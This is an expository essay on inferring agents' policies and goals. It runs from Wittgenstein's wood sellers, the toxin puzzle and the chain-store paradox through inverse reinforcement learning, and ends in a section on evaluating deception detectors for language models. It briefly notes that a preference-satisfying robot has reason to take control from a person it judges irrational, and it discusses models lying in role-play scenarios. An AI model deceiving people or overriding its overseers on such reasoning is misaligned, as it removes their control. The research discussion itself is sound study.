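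Barry Stroud doubted that we can fully understand the sellers. According to Riegelnik's *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, Stroud thought that their behaviour seems comprehensible at first, but becomes less so the more we interpret it using our own categories. Suppose they believe that a pile covering more ground contains more wood. We could ask them whether a plank becomes more wood when somebody turns it from its edge onto its side, or whether a carpenter who runs short of timber only has to spread out what he has left. If they say yes, we no longer know what they mean by "wood" or "more", and if they say no, we no longer know what they mean when they justify their prices. In *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity*, Philie writes that Stroud's general view was that we can understand the idea of people with a different way of life, and even a different arithmetic, without being able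 to understand their concepts.

Canfield (1975), in *Anthropological Science Fiction and Logical Necessity*, denies that such a practice must contain a hidden contradiction. Wittgenstein only sketched the sellers' customs, so we can fill in the details by supposing that these people never make the connections between practices that would lead to trouble. They may price wood by area in the market and count planks when they build, without ever comparing the two.

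David Cerbone (in *The New Wittgenstein*, edited by Crary and Read, 2000) locates the problem in our interpretation. He suggests imagining that the sellers' word for the wider pile is "plonk", so that a word that sounds like "more" does not mislead us. They say that a pile has become plonk wood when somebody spreads it out. If they also ask for "plonk silver" when they want more coins, perhaps "plonk" means something like "more valuable". They may prefer wide piles for their beauty or for religious reasons, in which case they have made no mistake about quantity. But Cerbone thinks Wittgenstein tells us too little about their lives to establish even that they are measuring anything. Tripodi is less doubtful, and takes them to have a different but conceivable practice in which the words we translate as "a larger amount" mean a larger area.

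A landlord might charge for rooms by floor area and ignore ceiling height. We understand his policy because we know that tenants use floor space for furniture and for moving around, so we don't assume he thinks a low, wide room contains more air than a tall, narrow one.

Whichever commentator is right, a visitor can ascribe to the sellers the policy of charging by area. He can use it to predict what they will ask for any pile, including piles that nobody has built yet. He can't safely ascribe to them the belief that wide piles contain more wood, or the policy of charging more for greater quantities. Because the practice at first seems senseless, he has a reason to doubt his description of it. To decide between descriptions, he would have to watch the sellers build houses, settle debts and quarrel over short deliveries.

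### A policy that is good to have and bad to carry out

The sellers' policy is puzzling because we can't see what they gain from it. Other policies are obviously beneficial to have, although nobody gains anything by carrying them out. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a single intention with this structure. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will determine whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to be paid. The money will be in her account hours before the time comes to drink it, and she is free to change her mind.

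If she plans to take the money without drinking the toxin, or to form the intention tonight and change her mind tomorrow, she does not intend to drink it. In the second case, she intends at most to have an intention. She would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, but when the afternoon comes, drinking can no longer affect whether she is paid.

The contract forbids her from giving herself another incentive to drink, such as by hiring a gunman to shoot her if she doesn't. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. She also can't persuade herself that only people who drink get paid, because she is the first person to get the offer.

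Kavka thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, not an inner command. If it were a command, the person offered the money could watch the clock and give herself the command at midnight. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so she can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. In Kavka's words, "One cannot intend whatever one wants to intend", just as a person can't believe whatever she wants to believe.

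Kavka allows one exception. Promising herself that she will drink might work if she were one of those strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. This standing policy would be worth a million dollars to her. An observer deciding whether to ascribe it to her can't consider only whether drinking makes sense, because people with this policy drink even when it doesn't.

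Suppose the billionaire repeats his offer every week. If she doesn't drink the toxin this week, she will remember that and may find it harder to form the intention next week. She therefore has an ordinary reason to drink, which is to protect her chance of another million. But if she knows that the offers will stop after twenty weeks, she has no such reason in the last week, so she can't then intend to drink. In the nineteenth week, she knows that she will fail in the twentieth whatever she does, so she has no such reason then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first.

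### Threats, and whether to keep to the plan

Kavka had raised a similar problem in 1978 about deterrence, where the intention is conditional. Suppose a country believes there is a 50 per cent chance that its neighbour will attack, which would cost it 100. If it sincerely intends to retaliate, and the neighbour knows this, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Retaliation would cost the country a further 50 and gain it nothing. Its expected costs are

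$$\text{without the policy: } 0.5 \times 100 = 50 \qquad \text{with the policy: } 0.1 \times (100 + 50) = 15$$

The policy is worth having, but if the neighbour attacks anyway, the government will lose 150 if it carries out the policy and only 100 if it doesn't. A government that expects to realise this after an attack may be no more able to form the intention to carry out the policy than the woman with the toxin was to form the intention to drink it.

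The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a plan, it can be rational to carry it out, even when a particular step brings no benefit. In the 1980s he applied this to retaliation, reasoning that a rational agent evaluates the policy as a whole rather than the act separately. His later, stricter test compares what the agent can expect if she continues with the plan to what she could have expected if she had never adopted it. The woman who drinks the toxin passes this test, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The government doesn't pass it when deterrence fails, because a loss of 150 is worse than anything it would have suffered without the threat.

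On Kavka's view, the woman never has a reason to drink, only reasons to intend to. Bratman also denies that drinking is rational, although he defends sticking to plans in other cases. His diner can expect to regret a second glass of wine, whereas the woman, with the million already in her account, can expect not to regret leaving the toxin alone. The diner's reason for sticking to a plan therefore doesn't apply to her. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model of the offer and found that it recommends a course of action he considers irrational.

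Holton is more sympathetic to drinking. He thinks it can be rational not to reconsider the resolution, at least in imaginary cases where a habit of sticking to such resolutions has good effects. Owens replies that the usefulness of a habit isn't enough to make sense of acting on it when the agent can clearly see that nothing favours the act. Owens's reply is persuasive if she stops to think about the act. But Holton suggests that she shouldn't stop to think, and the runner in the rain shows that people can sometimes manage that.

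Derek Parfit argued, against Gauthier, that a good reason to become disposed to act in a certain way doesn't make the acts themselves rational. In his example, based on one from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. He then says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them, so the threats no longer have any effect. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", because taking the drug was rational but what the man does under its influence is not.

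These philosophers disagree about what a fully rational agent could intend or do, but none of their views lets an observer assume that a government has no policy of costly retaliation. If Gauthier's earlier view is right, a rational government can have the policy and carry it out. If Kavka is right, a rational government would have difficulty forming the intention to retaliate, but its ministers may be less than fully rational, or proud of never going back on their word. Parfit's example shows that they may even have good reason to make themselves irrational. So the neighbour would be unwise to attack just because he can prove that retaliation would be pointless.

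He also has little behaviour to use as evidence. A policy of retaliation that deters every attack is never carried out, so a government that would retaliate and one that is bluffing can have the same peaceful record.

### The chain store

Business rivals often have more evidence, because a firm may face the same decision many times in public. In 1978, the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor 1. If the competitor enters, the chain can either share the market, which earns them 2 each, or start a price war, which earns them both nothing.

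A policy of always fighting would earn the chain more than sharing every market if it deterred enough competitors. Fighting the first three and frightening off the other 17 would earn it $17 \times 5 = 85$, whereas sharing every market would earn it only $20 \times 2 = 40$. But in the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it does better to share. Everyone can work this out in advance, so fighting in the nineteenth town won't deter the last competitor, and the chain does better to share there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so the chain should share in every town and every competitor should enter.

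Selten accepted the logic, but said that if he ran the chain himself, he would still fight early competitors. He expected this to work on real people, and he called the conflict a paradox.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed how a small doubt can change the result. Suppose the competitors think there is a slight chance that the chain is of an unusual kind that prefers to fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because giving way once would reveal that it is ordinary. Competitors who understand this may stay out of the early towns. An ordinary chain begins to give way only towards the end, when there is less reputation left to protect.

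Fighting achieves nothing if a chain store's competitors are certain that nobody would have a policy of always fighting. But if they think such a policy is even slightly possible, a chain without it can profit by acting as though it had one. Whether fighting is sensible therefore depends partly on whether others are willing to ascribe to the chain a policy that seems senseless.

### A precondition or a weight

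The competitors' position can be worked out with Bayes' rule. Suppose a new competitor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an established firm always fights. Otherwise, the firm is an opportunist that fights half the time, independently on each occasion. After the firm has fought $n$ competitors in a row, the probability that it always fights is

$$P(\text{always fights} \mid n \text{ fights}) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5^n}$$

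Each fight doubles the odds that the firm always fights rather than being an opportunist, because an opportunist fights with a probability of one half. The table also shows the probability the competitor should give to the firm fighting next time.

| Fights so far | Probability that it always fights | Probability that it fights next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
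| 6 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

If a competitor gains 6 by entering when the firm doesn't fight and loses 1 when it does, entering is worthwhile as long as the probability of a fight is below 6/7, or about 0.86. The sixth competitor should still enter, and the seventh should stay out.

Another competitor reasons that every price war costs the firm money, so no firm could have a policy of always fighting. She gives the policy a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule it stays at zero however many fights she sees. She still thinks the next fight is as likely as not and expects to gain 2.5 by entering, but if the firm does always fight, she loses 1 every time. After twenty fights in a row, she has to say that an event with less than a one in a million chance has happened, and that she has learned nothing about the firm from it.

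She will ascribe the policy only if it is sensible. The competitor who started at 5 per cent may agree with her that it is foolish, but he uses that opinion only to set his starting odds. If he had found the policy far more foolish and started with odds of a million to one against it, he would have needed 20 fights to reach even odds, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. His low opinion would have delayed his conclusion, but a long enough record could still have changed his mind.

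How quickly a competitor learns whether a firm always fights depends on what he thinks an opportunist would do. If opportunists fight nine times in ten to protect their reputations, six fights raise the probability that the firm always fights only from 0.05 to 0.09. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary chain would fight every competitor in the early towns, so a fight there is no evidence about which kind of chain it is. To distinguish a firm that follows the policy from one that imitates it, a competitor needs to see what the firm does when its reputation no longer matters, perhaps because it is about to leave the business or because nobody else will hear of the fight.

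The right weight also depends on whose information and aims the observer uses to judge the policy. If a policy seems pointless to her but would make sense to someone with the agent's information and aims, she has little reason to start with a low probability. The supervisor should lower her estimate that a guard is deliberately protecting the useless door much more if he has read the break-in reports than if he hasn't. She can check her starting estimates against how often people in his position have turned out to have policies she would have called senseless.

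Even if a policy seems impossible to follow, an observer should rarely assign zero probability to an agent following it. He may be sure that no ordinary investor can tell which day will be the cheapest of the year, but he can't be as sure that this investor is ordinary. If he had ruled out that she was following the rule, he would not have thought to ask who was telephoning her.

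## Inferring an objective when the agent may be irrational

A competitor of the chain store only has to predict whether the store will fight, but someone who wants to help an agent also needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward function that an agent's behaviour serves, given that behaviour and a model of the agent's environment. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that Rudolf Kalman asked a version of the same question about control systems in 1964.

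A robot that only has to copy the guard can use any reward function that reproduces his behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, contrast this with learning what an agent actually prefers, which requires more than a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour. Predicting what the guard will do when his circumstances change also requires more than a good fit.

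### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell began by finding every reward function for which a known policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition. Suppose the policy takes action $a_1$ in every state. It is optimal if and only if, for every state $i$ and every other action $a$,

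$$\big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for being in each state, and $P_a(i)$ lists the probabilities of reaching each state by taking action $a$ in state $i$. The matrix $P_{a_1}$ collects these lists for $a_1$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward an agent expects from each state if it keeps to the policy. The condition therefore means that no other action, in any state, would lead to a higher expected total.

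Suppose the guard's north door is either locked or unlocked, with rewards $R_L$ and $R_U$. Locking it leads to the locked state and leaving it alone leads to the unlocked state. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. If he always locks the door, the locked state is worth $10R_L$ in total and the unlocked state is worth $R_U + 9R_L$. The condition becomes

$$10R_L - (R_U + 9R_L) = R_L - R_U \ge 0$$

Locking the door is optimal for the guard as long as he values a locked door at least as much as an unlocked one. Rewards of 1 and 0 for locked and unlocked satisfy this, and so do 1,000 and 0, or −2 and −3. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, because every policy then earns the same amount and is therefore optimal.

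To avoid such solutions, Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Komanduru and Honorio's version limits the size of rewards and penalises large ones. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a small penalty gives $R_L = 1$ and $R_U = -1$ for the guard, while a large enough penalty gives zero again. Nothing in the guard's behaviour shows that he hates an unlocked door as much as $R_U = -1$ implies.

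### Noisy rationality

Ng and Russell's condition also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. An observer who assumed this about chess players would have to conclude that the losers wanted to lose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes a similar criticism of economists who read preferences directly from choices, because failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

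Many methods instead assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are more likely but not certain:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures the agent's competence, as it did in the mouse and cheese example.

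With two actions, the log odds of locking are $\beta$ times the difference in value between locking and not locking. If the guard locks the door nine times in ten, this product is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. A reward of zero everywhere would make him lock it only half the time, so his behaviour now rules that out. The observer still can't tell whether he is careful and cares a little about locking, or is careless and cares a lot, because his behaviour determines only the product. But multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which outcomes he prefers.

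Under the formula, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, and each choice is independent of the others. If someone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly each time, the chance of ten wrong choices in a row is one in ten billion. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and sees ten wrong choices in a row will therefore conclude that the person wanted what he chose, so she will misjudge the goals of people who make the same mistake every time.

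### Changing the circumstances

Even if the guard is noisily rational and the observer knows exactly how likely he is to take each action, she can't determine his reward function from one environment.

Cao and colleagues prove this for a closely related model, in which an agent gives up some reward to keep its choices random. If $\pi$ is the observed policy, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $\lambda$ the weight the agent gives to randomness, then the possible reward functions are

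$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

The observer can freely choose the function $v$, which gives the total value of being in each state. For each choice, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy. With two states and two actions, for example, there are four rewards to find. The policy gives two independent numbers, the probability of locking the door in each state, so two numbers remain free.

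These free numbers matter because they mix up what an agent gets from an act now with what it gets from the consequences later. Suppose the guard gets $h$ from locking the door and $g$ one step later from having it locked. With $\lambda = 1$, his log odds of locking it are $h + \gamma g$. One guard dislikes getting up but wants the door locked ($h = -1$, $g = 4$). Another enjoys turning keys and doesn't care about the door ($h = 1$, $g = 0$). If $\gamma = 0.5$, both have log odds of 1 and lock the door 73 per cent of the time.

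Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 makes the two guards behave differently. The guard who wants the door locked now locks it 93 per cent of the time, while the one who enjoys turning keys still locks it 73 per cent of the time. A supervisor might raise $\gamma$ by leading the guards to expect to stay in the job longer, since a guard who may be gone tomorrow has less reason to care what happens then. She could also tell the guards apart by breaking the lock so that turning the key does nothing. The first guard would then turn the key only 27 per cent of the time, and the second would turn it as often as before.

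Cao and colleagues show that observing the policy under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if adjustments that leave behaviour unchanged can make two different reward functions fit in both environments. For example, a guard with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a lock that works half the time has log-odds of $h + 0.45g$. So does a guard with $\gamma = 0.45$ and a lock that always works. The supervisor therefore learns nothing new about $h$ and $g$ from the second case, even though both the discount factor and the lock have changed.

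She may not be able to put one guard in two situations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead studies two experts who have the same reward function but different environments or discount factors. To use two guards this way, she must already know that they want the same thing.

### Planners and rewards

These experiments work only if the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into acts. This procedure is called a planner, and it includes all the agent's biases. Perfect rationality and noisy rationality are two examples. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer doesn't know the planner but knows everything else about the agent's circumstances and behaviour, including what it would do in every possible situation.

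A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. If the agent's policy is $\pi$, the observer has to find a pair for which

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return $\pi$ whatever the reward. The agent's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

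Suppose the guard can either lock the north door or leave it, and he always locks it. At least three pairs produce this policy:

| Planner | Reward for locking | Reward for leaving | Why he locks the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Locking is best |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Locking is worst |
| Indifferent to reward: always locks | 0 | 0 | He would lock it whatever the reward |

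Further experiments can't separate the rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts of the guard. Suppose the supervisor rewires the locks and the guard turns the other key, which keeps the north door locked. On the rational account, he does so because he wants it locked. On the anti-rational account, he hates having it locked and reliably chooses what he hates. On the indifferent account, he has no preference, and his planner contains an instruction to turn the other key when the locks are rewired. A complete policy already includes his response to every experiment, so the observer can construct all three pairs of planner and reward to match it.

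Which pair she chooses makes no difference to her predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the pairs to two scientific theories that make identical predictions, either of which a scientist can use. But people also use someone's preferences to decide what to do for them. A robot that wants to please the guard should keep the door locked if the rational account is true and unlocked if the anti-rational account is true. If the guard is indifferent, it doesn't matter what the robot does.

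The robot can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If the robot locks the door and the guard wants it open as much as possible, he gets −1 when he could have had 1, a loss of 2. The opposite mistake loses just as much. The robot's best option is to toss a coin, which limits the average loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

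### Why the simplest pair need not be right

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't eliminate the hypothesis that the guard is anti-rational and hates locked doors, even though it sounds contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns any program that produces a pair into one that produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code can also turn the policy into any of the three pairs, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be. The indifferent pair uses the policy as the planner and sets the reward to zero. The rational pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for everything else. This reward function implies that if the guard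 stumbles to the wrong door when half asleep, he wanted to go there. The anti-rational pair uses the negative of that reward function and a planner that minimises reward.

A description that people would find reasonable probably has to contain more information, because it must separate the guard's mistakes from his aims and specify the size of each mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such differences.

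Suppose the shortest program for the guard's policy takes 1,000 bits, a degenerate pair takes 1,020, and the reasonable pair takes 1,050. An observer who halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit will favour the degenerate pair over the reasonable one by $2^{30}$ to one, or about a billion to one. Since both pairs fit the guard's behaviour perfectly, watching him for longer won't change these odds.

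Two parts of the argument are open to dispute. A program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that such a language would itself be unreasonable, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. They also only conjecture that human-like pairs are more complex, and they support this mainly with qualitative arguments.

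Their result about opposites doesn't need this conjecture. If a reasonable planner and reward function produce the policy, the opposite planner paired with the opposite reward function produces it too, and describing the reversal takes only a few more bits. So even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, simplicity would give the observer little reason to prefer it to a pair that reverses everything the agent wants. The unsigned score of MacDermott and colleagues similarly fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite, since it rates a mouse that always flees cheese as highly as one that always seeks it.

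A policy may be simple only because it comes from a real goal, and the shortest program for the guard's policy might contain his real planner and reward function as separate parts. That would give the observer a reason to examine how the program works as well as how long it is. The rule of choosing the shortest pair would still fail, because a degenerate pair can use that entire program as the planner and add a reward of zero.

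### Assumptions from outside the behaviour

In terms of probability, the observer needs to know how likely the policy would be if the agent had a certain reward function:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

She can't calculate this without $P(p)$, her prior probability for each planner, which she can't get from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions she has to add "normative" because some of them are about what counts as approximately rational. They compare their result to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison is a little loose, because what the guard wants is a fact about him, whether or not anyone ought to satisfy it.

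People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions. But the agreement has limits. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

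Researchers can still use evidence to make their assumptions about planners more accurate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two approaches: learning the planner from data or adding known human errors to it by hand.

Rohin Shah and colleagues investigated learning a person's biases from behaviour in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). One way is to watch people perform tasks whose goals the observer already knows. For example, the supervisor could run drills in which she pays the guard for locking whichever door an actor playing a thief approaches. If he often chooses the north door even when he can hear the actor to the south, she learns that he favours the north door when he is trying to stop a thief. The same choice during a real alarm is then no longer strong evidence that he has some other goal.

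This helps only if he wants the money. An anti-rational guard who hated money would earn just as much, so she can't tell from the drills alone that he was trying to be paid. She also has to assume that he plans the same way at real alarms. Both assumptions are reasonable for a human employee, but they come from what she knows about people.

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modelled particular human errors. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they used Bayesian methods to work out a person's preferences and biases at the same time. One of these biases was hyperbolic discounting, which makes people overvalue rewards that are very close in time.

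Suppose Bratman's diner values a reward of size $r$ that is $t$ hours away at $r/(1+t)$. A second glass of wine is worth 4, and a productive evening is worth 10 but comes four hours after the wine. At dinner, she values the glass at 4 and the evening at $10/5 = 2$, so she drinks. Ten hours earlier, she values the glass at $4/11 \approx 0.36$ and the evening at $10/15 \approx 0.67$, so she prefers the evening. If she drinks the second glass night after night, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she prefers wine to work. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both the drinking and why she asks a friend every morning to take the bottle away after the first glass.

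The morning request is informative because the model allows only a few kinds of error. If the observer allowed every possible planner, she could explain both the request and the drinking by saying that the diner loves wine but plans against that preference in the mornings.

A bias can even make goals easier to infer if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which an agent can move towards either of two rewards near a hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever reward it prefers, so its behaviour doesn't reveal its preference. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more.

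### Evidence beyond choices

If the supervisor asks the guard what he wants, his answer is also behaviour, so his complete policy already includes it. An anti-rational guard who wants to be understood will describe his goals wrongly. To treat what he says as evidence, the supervisor must assume that he generally tells the truth and knows what he wants.

Evidence from inside the agent is different, because two agents can follow the same policy by different methods. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Given the cards on the table, only a pair of tens could beat her two kings. Bob is unlikely to hold them, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing.

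Now suppose the observer can read the procedure in Alice's head. Two different procedures could lead her to the same action, calling. If hers estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she seems to want the money. She seems to want Bob to win if it instead estimates her chance from his manner and calls when that chance is below a half.

To interpret the procedure, the observer has to know which parts represent the cards, Bob's manner, and the chance of winning. Variable names in a computer program suggest this, although they can be wrong, but a brain has no such labels. So looking inside the agent still requires assumptions, but these are about what its internal states represent, and an observer may be able to test them by changing the cards and seeing which states change.

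### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Any model of how a person plans is likely to be imperfect. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that most algorithms use one of three simple models, all of which treat people as noisily optimal, so the models are wrong in most situations. This would matter little if a small error in the planning model caused only a small error in the inferred goal.

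Skalse and Abate investigate whether it does. Suppose the observer assumes planner $f$ while the agent actually uses planner $g$. She sees the policy $g(R_2)$ and infers a reward function $R_1$ for which $f(R_1)$ is the same policy. The main requirement in their definition of robustness is that

$$\text{if } f(R_1) = g(R_2), \text{ then } d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon$$

The distance $d$ ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, so it is safe to pursue one in place of the other. The assumed planner is robust if the inferred reward function is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

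They work out exactly which errors a wide class of planners can tolerate, and conclude that very mild errors in the planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't establish how often real applications go this badly wrong.

For example, suppose the guard slightly prefers the north door locked, and if he were noisily rational, he would lock it 51 per cent of the time. Because he is a little lazy, which the observer's model leaves out, he locks it 49 per cent of the time. The observer infers that he prefers it unlocked, which is the opposite of his real preference and so at the maximum distance of 1 from it. More data makes this worse, because after 100,000 alarms she can be almost certain that he locks the door less than half the time, and so almost certain of the wrong conclusion.

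A nearly indifferent guard might not mind the mistake, but a small error in the assumed discount factor can also make an observer misjudge a strong preference. Suppose he is only just willing to give up a reward of 1 today for a bonus in 100 days. If his discount factor is 0.99 a day, the bonus is worth $1/0.99^{100} \approx 2.7$ to him. An observer who assumes 0.98 will calculate $1/0.98^{100} \approx 7.5$. If he values a day off at 5, she will give him the bonus, though he would much rather have the day off.

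An observer can also be wrong about the options an agent has. If a man has lost the key to the south door, locking the north door doesn't show that he prefers to lock that one. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can be catastrophic for the inference.

These results also qualify the benefit of observing an agent in varied environments. If the observer assumes exactly the right noisily rational planner, she is guaranteed to infer a reward function that ranks policies correctly in the environment she has studied, and she can learn the rest from other environments. Neither is guaranteed if the planner she assumes is only nearly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines ambiguity about the reward function and errors in the assumed planner together.

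### Assuming that the goal is sensible

Observers can also make assumptions about the goal. The guard in the earlier example keeps locking the north door after reading the break-in reports. If his supervisor assumes that he plans well, she must ascribe an unusual goal to him, such as helping the thieves or keeping the north door locked for its own sake. If she instead assumes that his goal is sensible, she must conclude that he plans badly.

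Assuming that the goal is sensible narrows the candidates. It rules out a guard who wants nothing, one who hates everything he brings about, and one whose only aim is to do exactly what he does, stumbles included. It also favours a reasonable pair over its opposite, because it is sensible to want thieves kept out but not to want them let in. Few other assumptions narrow the candidates as much, and this one will often be right among people with similar needs and upbringing.

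Considering only sensible goals fails when the agent's aims are unlike the observer's. Suppose a guard wants the north door locked for its own sake and pursues this goal well. A supervisor who considers only sensible goals will treat his success as a mistake. She may post him at the south door to help him, and so prevent him from doing what he wants. A machine could make the same error on a larger scale. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot designed to satisfy a person's preferences has a reason to take control away from that person if it thinks he pursues them irrationally.

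Enough price wars could convince a doubtful competitor that a firm will always fight. But if the supervisor will ascribe any planner at all to the guard, she can explain everything he does as a failed attempt to keep thieves out, so her initial opinion about his goal never changes.

She can avoid this by allowing only mistakes she has reason to think people make, such as forgetting, acting in haste or misreading a report. Those mistakes might explain why he locked the wrong door last night, but they don't easily explain why he tests the lock every evening, pays for its repairs himself and turns down a better-paid job at the south door. After seeing this, she should begin to believe that he wants the north door locked, even if she can't see why anyone would.

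## Ascribing goals to language models

The supervisor could work out her guard's goals partly because she knew what people usually want and which mistakes they make. Observers know much less about a large language model, a program trained on text to produce more text. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this makes it hard to test methods for detecting deception. Testers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive, but whether an example is deceptive depends on what the model believes and wants.

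With animals, observers can usually assume a few drives, such as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, and infer beliefs from behaviour. If a hungry dog walks past a bowl of food, it probably hasn't noticed the food. With a language model, both the goal and the beliefs are uncertain. Smith and colleagues argue that saying a model wants to reduce its errors in training is like saying every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which is not something animals think about.

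Observers also have little chance to compare what a model says with what it does if the model only chats. If a man says that the ice on a pond is safe but walks around it, his route is good evidence of what he believes. If a chat model asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, both are only statements, and neither is better evidence of what the model believes. Models that can run programs or send emails provide more evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say.

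### Lies, roles and changed beliefs

Researchers often try to make a model lie by putting it in a story. One prompt that Smith and colleagues examine casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security incident nobody else has noticed. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. Gemini may not have been lying to anyone here, just as a novelist isn't lying when writing a liar's dialogue.

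A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini give up this claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and Gemini almost always dropped its roles in the fictional scenarios once they said it could stop role-playing. They think Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen, in which case it was mistaken about its identity rather than lying.

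This makes experiments harder to interpret. The supervisor could tell her guard by radio that the building was empty and assume that he either believed her or didn't. If a researcher tells a model that nobody is watching, the model may believe this or take it as an instruction to play a character nobody is watching.

### The dog at the door

An agent may clearly cause a false belief without trying to. Smith and colleagues adapt a classification from research on animals that separates three kinds of deception. In the first, an animal deceives just by its appearance, as a stick insect deceives predators by looking like a twig. In conditioned deception, an animal responds to its circumstances, but by instinct or learned habit, as when an opossum plays dead. In tactical deception, an agent acts because of the effect it expects to have on someone else's mind. For example, a poker player who bluffs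 would bet differently if he thought his opponent could see his cards.

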